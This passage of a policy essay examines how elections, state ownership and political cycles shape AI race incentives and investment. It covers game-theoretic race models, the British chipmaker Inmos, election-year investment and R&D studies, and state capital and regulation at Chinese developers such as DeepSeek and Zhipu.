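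If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10p and racing yields 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back if p is at least one-ninth, or about 11%. The threshold is this low because the model assigns mutual restraint a generous payoff of 10. If the payoff were only 3, p would have to be at least 50%. Elections affect a state's estimate of p because the next US president might abandon the agreement. With a payoff of 10, holding back would still be the better choice despite considerable doubt about the next president, but with a payoff of 3 it might not be.

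The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. The US thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), combines the two approaches. Two states each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is a loss of C, while a safe win is worth 1. Unlike in the basic model, C can be greater than 1. With equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), the formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause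 if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

Each government acts on its own estimate of C, and a new government may estimate it differently. If one president puts C at 3 and the next puts it at 1, the US goes from wanting a mutual pause to racing regardless, even though the technology has not changed. This would be a partisan cycle, although the model does not include political parties.

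Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say a US national project would make safeguards easier to impose centrally. Using judgement rather than calculation, they still rate its risk of losing control of AI as high, the same as for lightly regulated companies, and its risk of war as higher.

### How an election shortens the time horizon

A race model treats a country as one player with fixed aims. In practice, the leader who accepts the drawbacks of a precaution may leave office before it brings any benefit.

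Here is an invented example. An incumbent can pay a cost c now for a benefit b that arrives after the next election, and counts the benefit only if re-elected, which has probability q. The incumbent acts if

qb ≥ c

Suppose a policy has a cost of c = 1 and a benefit of b = 1.5, so it is worth adopting. An incumbent with a 60% chance of re-election expects a benefit of only 0.9 and rejects it. The incumbent adopts the policy only if the probability of re-election, q, is at least two-thirds.

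The same rule produces an opportunistic cycle. Suppose the benefit takes two years to arrive and a term lasts four. In the first half of the term, the benefit arrives before the vote, so the incumbent counts all of it and acts. In the second half, the same incumbent rejects the same policy unless q is at least two-thirds. The rule can also lead an incumbent to rush a project. If a gain of 1 comes now and a harm of 1.5 comes after the vote, an incumbent whose q is below two-thirds goes ahead.

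Few politicians are quite this selfish. Let k be what the policy is worth to the incumbent after losing office, so that the incumbent acts if

qb + (1 − q)k ≥ c

The first version of the model set k, the value an incumbent places on the benefit when out of office, to 0. An incumbent who cares half as much about the benefit when out of office has k = 0.75 and acts if q, the chance of re-election, is at least one-third. One who cares equally in or out of office has k = 1.5 and acts whatever the value of q. The value of k matters most for a US president in a second term, who cannot run again and so has q = 0.

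An incumbent may also want to limit what a successor can do. Alesina and Tabellini (1987) modeled governments that disagree about which public goods to buy in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*. By borrowing, a government can spend on what it prefers today and leave its successor less to spend on other things. In their model, debt is larger when the parties disagree more and when the current government is less likely to be re-elected.

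In the formula, this means k can be greater than b. With c = 1, b = 0.8 and k = 1.5, the incumbent acts only if the chance of re-election is below about 71%. A government that expects to lose might therefore pass an AI safety law that it would have skipped if it were sure of staying. The same motive can just as easily lead to bad policies. Alesina and Tabellini found more debt than a planner acting for society would choose, and a departing government could also lock in a reckless building programme.

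### Whether secure rulers would be more careful

A ruler who is certain to stay in office has q = 1 and acts whenever b is at least c. This is the best argument that governments without competitive elections can plan ahead. But b is the benefit as the ruler sees it. If a precaution prevents harm worth 1.5 to the public and the ruler counts only half of that, b is 0.75 and the ruler never acts, however secure. An elected leader who has a 70% chance of winning and counts the full 1.5 expects a benefit of 1.05 and acts.

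Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies, on average, mind a disaster less than democracies do. Under this assumption, races with more autocracies are riskier, partly because a democracy facing a careless rival also takes fewer precautions. They base the assumption on research suggesting that democracies take more care to limit military casualties. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about AI, and an autocrat who fears losing control of the country to an AI might be very careful.

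### Models with both ownership and elections

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no model of AI development that includes both state ownership and elections, though a single search can miss one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out elections, and note that the four-year US cycle may favour short-term decisions against the country's long-term interest. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) traces in detail how chips, electricity, water and skilled workers limit a nation's AI power, but treats each nation as a single decision-maker. An older model by Naudé and Dimitri, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, covers a race inside one country, where taxes and public procurement can make the competitors more cooperative.

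Economists have studied state ownership and elections together outside AI, mostly in work on privatisation. In *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002), a government sells cheap shares to middle-income voters, who then have a reason to vote against left-wing parties whose policies would lower the shares' value. LSE's *how the electoral cycle affects the link between privatisation and corruption* (2024) describes a game-theoretic model and, based on it, advises young democracies with weak institutions to avoid such sales during election campaigns. By the same logic as in Biais and Perotti, citizens who held shares in AI companies would have a reason to oppose safety rules that cut profits.

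A rough combination of the race and the election is possible with the formulas above. Take two states with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information about capability. Suppose that each leader enjoys a victory in the race before the next vote, but suffers from a disaster only if still in office afterwards, with probability q. The equilibrium safety level becomes

s = 1.5 − 1/q

or zero if that is negative. When both leaders are sure to stay, s is 0.5, as before. At q = 0.8 it is 0.25, and at q = two-thirds it is zero, so the risk of disaster goes from 50% to 75% to 100%.

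Ownership would determine whose time horizon affects the safety level. A politician facing a vote may choose that level directly if the state owns the developer, whereas an election affects private managers' choice only through the rules the government sets. Private managers also have short horizons, since investors may want results well before any election.

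## Inmos and the evidence from older technologies

Besides formulas for what a leader with a short time horizon might do, there is a record of what governments and companies did with older technologies. The British chipmaker Inmos comes close to a state-owned AI developer. A Labour government put public money into the new company in 1978, and less than a year later the Conservatives took office, wanting the state to own less of industry. Economists have also compared thousands of companies in years with and without elections, and Chinese firms before and after privatisation.

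### The second £25 million

Iann Barron founded Inmos in July 1978 with Richard Petritz and Paul Schroeder. The money came from the National Enterprise Board, which Labour had set up in 1975 to invest in industry for the state. The board contracted to buy £25 million of shares, and the company planned on another £25 million after that. Inmos based its designers in Bristol but made its first big investment in Colorado Springs.

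Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the election of May 1979. That December, the board advised the new government to make the second payment, and ministers took seven months to decide. According to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, a junior minister, Michael Marshall, still expected a statement "fairly soon" in March 1980. He put the board's total investment at no more than £50 million. Hansard also records that Labour's John Silkin moved a motion deploring the delay on 1 July.

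MPs disagreed about delaying a second investment in Inmos, according to Hansard. Michael Grylls, a Conservative, suggested letting the Colorado Springs investment mature first, since nobody knew whether Inmos would succeed. Gwilym Roberts, a Labour MP, said a few days after Silkin's motion that the delay was damaging the company and adding to the cost. The industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, disliked subsidies. When another Conservative told him that paying would mean taking a businessman's decision, he called this "right or nearly right" but added that "an inheritance is involved", according to Hansard.

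The government announced on 29 July 1980 that it would fund an Inmos factory in South Wales, according to Hansard. It was already considering a sale, as the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's index of Thatcher's papers lists a 25 July briefing on more money for Inmos, regional grants, and disposal of the board's shares.

Labour's contract seems to have protected the first £25 million. The board had a legal duty to pay it, and had drawn £20.5 million of it from the industry department by June 1980, according to Hansard's *Inmos Limited*. The payment that stalled had no contract. This looks like a weak partisan cycle, since the Conservatives slowed Labour's project but didn't stop it. Labour went further in 2024, when it cancelled a computing programme soon after taking office.

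The Inmos case is less clear on whether state ownership makes a developer easier to direct. Ministers told Parliament that the board should decide when to draw the money and whether to propose a sale, and that the company should choose its exact site. Yet the new factory went to South Wales rather than Bristol, where the designers were. The government apparently got its preferred region by offering new money and regional grants, which it could also have offered to a private firm.

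### The transputer and the sale

Inmos first sold memory chips and, despite early production problems, won a large share of the world market for static memory. Barron's longer-term aim was the transputer, a microprocessor with its own memory and direct links to other transputers, so that many could work on one problem at once. In the early 1980s, ordinary processors seemed to have reached a limit, and many engineers expected parallel machines of this kind to replace them.

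In 1984 Thorn EMI, a British electronics and entertainment group, bought the state's 76% stake for £95 million, which valued the whole company at £125 million. The price was nearly double the £50 million that the board had agreed to invest, but this comparison overstates the state's gain because British prices had risen by more than three-quarters since 1978 and the £50 million excludes regional grants and any later support.

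Thorn EMI sold Inmos to the chipmaker SGS-Thomson in 1989. The transputer influenced later designs but never became the standard its supporters had hoped for. Accounts of what went wrong usually mention the collapse in memory prices in 1985, an unfamiliar programming language and the late arrival of the next transputer. Ordinary processors also kept improving and ran the software customers already had. Most of these problems would have hurt Inmos under any owner. A patient state might have kept paying through the bad years, though the money might have gone to a design customers didn't want.

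### Investment falls before elections

Grylls's argument for waiting resembles the one economists use to explain how companies behave around elections. An investment such as a factory is hard to reverse, so if an election might change its value, a company can avoid an expensive mistake by waiting for the result.

Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles*, found that companies invested an average of 4.8% less in national election years than in other years, after allowing for growth opportunities and economic conditions. They studied listed companies in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005, many of them American, according to Calabria (2011), in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*. An earlier version of the paper also found that companies held 5.4% more cash in the year leading up to an election, which fits the idea that they were postponing projects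 they could afford. Investment fell more when the result was close and in industries that depend heavily on politics.

Julio and Yook (2013) found in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* that US companies also put less money into their foreign affiliates just before elections. This drop was larger than the drop in domestic investment, and larger still in countries that tend to reverse their policies.

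Most of the lost investment seems to come back. The finance researcher Candace Jens studied elections for US state governors, whose effects are easier to separate from national booms and recessions because the elections don't all happen in the same year. Investment usually recovered in the following quarters, though not completely, according to Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* (2016).

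### Patents fall afterwards

New inventions take longer to pay off than factories, so they might respond differently to elections. Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *What Affects Innovation More*, using US patents from 1976 to 2010 by inventors in 43 countries. For each manufacturing industry in each country, they compared patent applications in the year after an election with those in other years, allowing for economic growth, the government's political leaning, and how many patents the industry was already producing.

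Patent applications fell by 1.8% in the year after an election. Citations, which measure how much later inventors drew on a patent, fell by 3.5%, though that estimate is less certain. Patents in the most-cited quarter fell by 2.3%, while the least-cited quarter showed no clear change, so elections seem to reduce important inventions more than minor ones. After 11 presidential elections with margins under 5%, patents fell by about 4.6% and citations by about 15%, but the sample is small and both estimates are imprecise.

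Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked whether it mattered who governed. On average, left-wing governments had neither more nor fewer patents than others. Right-wing governments had no fewer patents either, but theirs were less original and drew fewer citations. The economists explain with a model why uncertainty about policy can matter more than the policy itself. Each party favours a different kind of innovation, and work that suits one party loses its value if the other wins. The difference between the parties matters more only if

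|gᵢ − gⱼ| / g > P

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the productivity of innovation under each party, g is its productivity under the party the company expects to win, and P is the chance that the other party wins. If innovation is 10% more productive under one party but there is a 40% chance of an upset, uncertainty about the result does more harm than the less favorable party would. In 35 of the 43 countries, neither side of politics was clearly better for patents.

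These results give little support to a partisan cycle in innovation. They don't fit an opportunistic cycle well either, because the fall comes from companies' caution rather than an incumbent's timing.

### Research spending can rise

A third group of economists found the opposite effect. In *The bright side of political uncertainty*, Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015) used 437 elections for US governors between 1976 and 2013 and 90,637 annual observations of companies. They compared research and development (R&D) spending, as a share of total assets, between companies in states about to elect a governor and companies elsewhere. The share averaged 8.27% in non-election years and was 0.38 percentage points higher in election years, an increase of 4.6%.

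The increase varied a good deal between elections and between companies:

| Comparison | Larger increase | Smaller increase |
|---|---|---|
| Close elections and others | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| Politically sensitive industries and others | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Companies with stronger and weaker competition | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| High-tech companies and others | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Industries where innovation is hard and others | 9.2% | 2.4% |

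A governor seeking re-election might have caused the rise in R&D by cutting taxes or spending more before the vote. To test this, Atanassov and colleagues looked at governors who had less to gain because term limits barred them from running again. R&D rose even more before those elections, which counts against an opportunistic cycle. When the researchers assigned election years to states at random, the effect disappeared.

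The final version, published in 2024, relies on close elections. Atanassov and colleagues again found a positive effect, which was stronger in high-tech and politically sensitive industries.

### How elections can delay factories and encourage research

An invented example shows why the same election can have both effects. A company can build a factory for $95 million that will be worth $100 million under current policy, earning $5 million. If an election will instead make the factory worth either $120 million or $80 million, with equal odds, building now still earns $5 million on average. But the company will wait, because building only after the good result earns $25 million half the time, or $12.5 million on average.

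Suppose instead that nobody can build the factory without $9 million of research, which must start before the vote to be finished in time. Under stable policy, the research costs more than the $5 million the factory would earn. With the election coming, the research gives the company a chance worth $12.5 million, so the company goes ahead. Atanassov gives a similar example with solar panels in Irwin-Gish (2025), *Research finds political uncertainty leads to growth, innovation*, where a $9 million research project is worth $7.26 million when policy is stable and $11.23 million when an election makes policy uncertain. Competition strengthens the effect, because a rival may develop the product first if the company waits.

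This explains how Jens, who measured capital investment, and Atanassov's team, who measured R&D, could find opposite signs around the same kind of election. Lower capital spending leaves a company with fewer assets, which raises R&D as a share of assets, but by too little to explain the result. If capital spending is 5% of assets and falls by 4.8%, R&D's share rises by about a quarter of 1%. Atanassov and colleagues got the same result when they measured R&D against sales.

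The results on patents are harder to explain, though differences between political systems may account for part of them. *Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty* reports that spending on intangible assets, which include research, fell by 4.47% in parliamentary election years, while fixed investment fell by up to 2.3% in presidential election years. Bhattacharya's team combined both kinds of system, whereas every US governor's election chooses an executive on a date set by law.

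The findings still conflict, however. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that elections also reduce R&D spending across their countries, while Atanassov and colleagues say that the increase they found holds in Julio and Yook's international sample. The difference may come from weighting, since a study of countries can give Uruguay as much weight as the United States, whereas a study of companies gives most weight to countries with many listed companies. Whether R&D rises or falls could also depend on what companies were already doing. *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D (2007)* describes a "caution effect", in which uncertainty makes companies slower to change their research budgets. Uncertainty therefore keeps spending lower than it would otherwise be when companies are raising their budgets, and higher when they are cutting them.

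### Whether state-owned firms innovate less

Inmos designed the transputer while the state owned most of its shares, so state ownership doesn't rule out original work. Larger samples suggest that state-owned firms often do less of it. In *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation*, Fang, Lerner and Wu (2017) studied Chinese state-owned firms before and after privatisation. Innovation rose after the sales, especially in cities that protected intellectual property well. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that private firms spent more on R&D than state-owned ones.

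The comparison between cities is the more convincing part. Officials choose which firms to sell, and if they sell the most promising ones first, innovation could rise afterwards even if the new owners changed nothing. That selection is a weaker explanation for why the rise was larger in cities where courts and officials enforced patents. A private owner gains more from a patent when the law protects it, while a state-owned firm may care less either way. Patent counts may therefore understate what state-owned firms invent, because those firms may have less reason to apply for patents.

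When local policy in a Chinese city becomes uncertain, state-owned firms may know more than their private competitors about what officials will do next, and some respond by innovating more. This response is stronger in cities where officials change often and where the firm has private rivals nearby. Selling state-owned firms in China tended to increase innovation, but the evidence doesn't show that state ownership always holds it back. Studies of Chinese state funding for AI firms provide more direct evidence about AI.

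### What applies to frontier AI

A frontier developer needs both research and enormous data centres, so the findings on capital investment and on R&D suggest different responses to an election. Data centres are expensive and hard to reverse, which is a reason to wait for the result. But waiting puts a company further behind in AI than in most industries. At the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found for the leading company supercomputers, the leading machines would become 64% more powerful during a six-month delay. An election effect of the usual size would be hard to notice, because a machine 4.8% less powerful than the leader, using Julio and Yook's figure, would be only about 18 days behind.

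The rise in R&D was largest among companies in high-tech, politically sensitive and competitive industries, and frontier AI is all three. The finding of Atanassov and colleagues is therefore the most likely to apply to AI, though the caution effect is a reason for doubt because AI developers are expanding their research quickly. With so few developers, who gets ahead may also matter more than how much the industry spends in total. Keum (2020) studies how policy uncertainty affects innovation by leading firms relative to those behind them.

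The patent results probably apply least to AI. AI developers keep much of their work secret, and a company can release several models in the time that Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed for an election to affect patent applications. All these studies report averages over large numbers of companies. An average fall of 4.8% is useful for predicting what thousands of firms will do, but it is of little use for predicting what five will do, especially when ministers make decisions about each one individually.

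In that respect Inmos is the better guide, despite being a single case from another century. Its £50 million in 1980 would be a few hundred million dollars in today's money, a small fraction of what xAI's Colossus cost. A government that inherited a state-owned frontier developer would face the same choice between funding it, ending the funding and selling it, but with far more money at stake each year. The findings on Chinese privatisation are less relevant because the firms in them were existing state enterprises, not new laboratories that a government had set up to compete at the frontier.

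None of the election studies shows that countries without competitive elections do better. Bhattacharya and colleagues left out China and the United Arab Emirates for lack of election data, and they compared each country only with itself in other years. Innovation in the US could dip after an election and still be higher than in a country that never holds elections. Governments can also create uncertainty without an election. China has occasionally suspended new share listings, leaving companies that already had approval to wait indefinitely. In *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, Cong and Howell found that these companies innovated less during the delay and for years after they listed.

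None of these studies measured safety. R&D spending includes both tests for dangerous capabilities and work on more capable models. The fall in patents that Bhattacharya and colleagues found could be good or bad, depending on what the missing inventions would have done. A company that delays a data centre until after an election may use the time for more testing, or it may cut tests later to catch up, and the investment figures would look the same in both cases.

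## State capital and private developers in China

China's leaders face no competitive national elections. Founders and private shareholders control several of the country's leading AI developers. State investors own part of some of these companies, and the government can influence the others without owning shares. People outside China still often assume that its AI companies belong to the state. In Intelligence Rising, players treated the Chinese government and Tencent almost as one team.

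### Who controls DeepSeek

DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 show in unusual detail what the state gets for its investment. The Hangzhou company became famous in early 2025 for powerful models that cost little to use. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had held nearly 90% of the company, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He contributed the largest sum in the round, about 20 billion yuan.

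Mint reports that the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund once planned to lead DeepSeek's funding round but ended up investing about $150 million. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) gives a valuation of $59.2 billion after the round, so the fund's stake was about 0.25%.

The state fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes and must keep their stakes for five years. The state fund bought its shares directly, has voting rights and can sell at any time. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify these details. The fund has too few votes to block anything Liang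 wants, but a direct shareholder can normally inspect a company's accounts and minutes, and that access may be worth more to the government than the votes.

The second round, in the autumn, reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. Its investors own 17.3% of DeepSeek through another partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that state capital supplied 27% of the money. The partner list in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) makes that figure plausible. China Mobile and Citic Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership, a fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78%, China Telecom holds 2.87%, and two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC hold 1.91% between them. These stakes total about 25%. If 27% is right, state investors in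 this round own about 4.7% of DeepSeek.

The outside investors in DeepSeek's second funding round cannot vote, as 郑 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). They invested through a partnership managed by a company that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, almost wholly owns. That company supplied 0.0001% of the partnership's capital but makes its decisions. Liang still holds about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to an estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*.

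杨 reports that one state investor stayed out of DeepSeek because its own rules did not allow it to join this kind of structure, and that investors who asked for better terms found almost no room to negotiate. An investor who wanted to direct DeepSeek would hardly have accepted such terms. China Mobile and China Telecom may simply want a profit and a business partner, since both sell cloud services.

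The government had influence over DeepSeek before it owned any shares in the company. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. If the report is accurate, a private company followed official guidance to its own detriment, then stopped when the guidance didn't work. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 model ran on Huawei chips.

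### Zhipu and Alibaba

Zhipu, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, relied on state money much earlier. In July 2025 two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, invested 1 billion yuan, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. State investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had also invested that spring. Zhipu was using up about 327 million yuan a month at the time, so the Shanghai money would have lasted about three months. Several cities were competing to host the company and none could fund it alone, so each had limited power over it.

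Before Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, its founders and their allies, who had agreed to vote together, held about 33% of its shares. The company raised HK$4.35 billion in the listing and now plans to list in Shanghai too, selling new shares worth 2 to 8% of its capital, according to RTHK (2026).

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, needs state money the least. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the board. In February 2025 the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds.

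| Developer | Who controls it | State shareholding | Other ties to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 0.2% with votes and 4.7% without | Guidance on chips; state telecoms firms as investors |
| Zhipu | Founders and allies, with about 33% before listing | Stakes held by city investors | Public-sector customers |
| Alibaba | Managers' partnership nominates most directors | 1% of a subsidiary | Content and competition regulators |

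No Chinese technology company lost more to a government campaign after 2020 than Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group, even though Alibaba has the smallest state stake of the three companies and would therefore be expected to have the most freedom.

### What funds, golden shares, contracts and party committees do

Zhipu's Shanghai backers belong to a wider system of local state investment that works mainly through government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city puts up part of a fund's capital and raises the rest from state-owned companies, banks and private investors. A manager then picks companies within government rules that usually specify an industry and often a place. Local funds have commonly required companies to open an office or factory nearby in return for investment. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to stop creating funds just to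 lure companies from elsewhere. Guidance funds give officials much more say over which industries and cities get money than over how a company trains or tests a model.

In China, golden shares are formally called special management shares. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In early 2023 an entity under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. These shares are usually meant to give officials a say over content and the appointment of editors, whereas the golden share in U.S. Steel concerns headquarters and investment. A Chinese golden share could in principle also cover a developer's decision to release a model, but the known examples involve news, video and social media.

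Ministries and state-owned companies can use procurement to require Chinese chips or to require that a model run in their own data centres. Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from models run in customers' own data centres, though many of those customers were private. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the latest five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services and national monitoring of computing capacity. Military contracts are harder to trace. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved with the armed forces, but an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military.

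The Communist Party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. The party committee in a state-owned company considers major decisions before the board does, but a private company's committee has no such formal power. It may do anything from organising study sessions to passing messages between managers and officials. Outsiders rarely learn what the committee does at a given developer, so its presence by itself is poor evidence of control.

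The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and argues that it makes nationalisation less likely, because Beijing can already get most of what it wants and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make a developer valuable. It predicts that even if a company became indispensable and resisted official guidance, Beijing would tighten licensing and compel government access before any seizure. The argument is persuasive about incentives, but the prediction is untested because the government has not yet had to deal openly with a defiant frontier developer.

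### Whether government funds choose well

Economists studying AI have examined guidance funds more closely than any other part of this system. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government funds with private venture capital, which buys shares in young companies in the hope of selling them at a profit. Government funds invested $912 billion over a decade, according to City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*, with AI a favoured target.

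Private funds cluster in rich coastal regions, while government funds also invest in poorer ones. Government funds choose AI companies that look weaker at the time of investment because they have produced less software, but those companies then grow faster than the ones private funds choose. Private investors also tend to follow the government. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, reports that 71% of AI companies with both kinds of investor received government money first. Private funds were especially likely to follow when a company had a weak record and its hometown government had invested in it directly.

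Beraja and colleagues interpret private investors as following the state because its investment gives them information. City officials know local companies that investors in Shanghai have never heard of, so other investors take the officials' backing as a sign that a company is worth considering. But private investors might also follow because state backing promises contracts and protection, even if the company is weak. The faster growth is ambiguous too, because a company that goes from two software products to four grows by 100%, while one that goes from 20 to 30 grows by only 50% but adds five times as many products. SCCEI says it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the cost.

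Fang, Lerner and Wu found that Chinese firms innovated more after privatisation. This does not contradict the points above, because a guidance fund usually takes a minority stake in a company that someone else runs.

### Police contracts and AI companies

Procurement can also help a company by giving it data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts with local police. Such a company may get access to surveillance video that no private customer could supply, and it can use what it learns in commercial products. To separate the effect of the data from the money and prestige that every contract brings, the economists compared contracts from police forces that had many surveillance cameras with contracts from forces that had few. Companies with contracts from the forces with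 more cameras later released substantially more commercial software.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion study written with Andrew Kao, examined why local governments buy facial recognition technology and whether it reduces protests. It combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government procurement contracts. Local purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest. To test whether these purchases reduced later protests, the economists used variation in the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather. Weather that normally brings protests had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

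The companies benefited as well, releasing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than in the period before and becoming more likely to export. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between police forces with many cameras and those with few, because officials may choose companies that were already expanding. News reports also miss many protests, and may miss more where censorship is strict.

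In these studies, the state influenced private companies by buying from them, and it bought in response to unrest, which follows no fixed calendar. It is uncertain whether the same would happen with language models. Police video is almost ideal training data for facial recognition, but language models are trained mostly on text and code, over which the government has no comparable monopoly.

### A political calendar without elections

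The Communist Party renews its leadership at a national congress every five years, most recently in October 2022, and the next is due in 2027. Five-year plans run on a separate cycle, and the current one covers 2026 to 2030. AI targets often match these dates. In August 2025, for example, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

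Local officials have shorter time horizons because their superiors decide every few years whether to promote them. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Such officials resemble elected incumbents who count only the benefits that arrive before the vote. Consistent with this, Gang Guo's *China's Local Political Budget Cycles* (2009) found that county spending per person grew fastest in a leader's third and fourth years in office, when a promotion decision was likely to be near.

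The theory that officials are promoted for economic growth is less secure at the top of the party. In 2012 Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that growth helped officials rise within the Central Committee. Connections to senior leaders, education and the ability to collect revenue did help. A mayor may therefore have more reason than a provincial party secretary to time a data centre around promotion decisions.

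Safety in China also follows a political cycle. Huihua Nie, Minjie Jiang and Xianghong Wang (2013) found fewer coal mine accidents and deaths during the annual meetings of provincial legislatures, when an accident would have embarrassed local leaders most. Officials apparently achieved this partly by cutting production for a few weeks. The equivalent for AI would be a pause in risky releases around the 2027 congress.

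Beraja and colleagues compare government and private funds by where they invest, which companies they choose, and which invest first. These comparisons do not show whether AI investment follows local leaders' terms in office. Testing that would require the date of each investment and how far into the local leader's term it was made. The test would be worthwhile because a venture fund can take ten years to pay out and few mayors stay that long, so an official who needs quick achievements would gain more from announcing a fund than from waiting for its results.

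### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

China's treatment of its technology companies is the strongest evidence against the idea that it pursues a steady strategy. On 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion, which would have been a world record. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators ten days earlier.

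In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July the internet regulator began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing. That same month the government barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which destroyed most of a large industry. In August regulators limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week.

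The policy changed in March 2022, when Vice-Premier Liu He called for an early end to the campaign as technology shares collapsed. In April the party's Politburo promised to complete it and support the companies' growth. Didi's app started accepting new users again in January 2023. In February 2025 Xi Jinping shook hands with Ma at a meeting of entrepreneurs that Liang also attended, and later that year a Private Economy Promotion Law took effect.

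All of this happened under one leader, without an election or a change of ruling party. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that such swings are built into the Chinese system. In her account, officials leave an industry alone while the leadership favours it. When the leadership turns against it, agencies compete to show zeal, and they go too far because few people dare to report the damage. They relax once the damage is too large to ignore. If she is right, a government without elections can lack the criticism that would regularly correct its policies, and so change them late and sharply.

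The softer language came six months before the party congress of October 2022, which might have influenced the timing, but the weak economy is a simpler explanation. Shanghai was in lockdown that spring, and year-on-year growth fell to 0.4% in the second quarter. Several of the concrete concessions came only after the congress. One congress is not enough evidence to determine whether the political calendar affected the timing.

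AI strategy was much steadier than the treatment of the companies. The national AI plan of 2017 set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and the crackdown left them in place. But regulators can still cancel a developer's listing at short notice. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The exchange and the securities regulator will have to approve it, which gives officials more leverage over Liang than their shares do.

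### What the safety rules require

China's main AI rule dates from August 2023, a year after the campaign eased, and appears to reflect that easing. An April 2023 draft would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version required them only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

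A company that wants to offer a chatbot with the potential to influence public opinion must first assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which include subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. A national standard based on the guidance took effect in November 2025.

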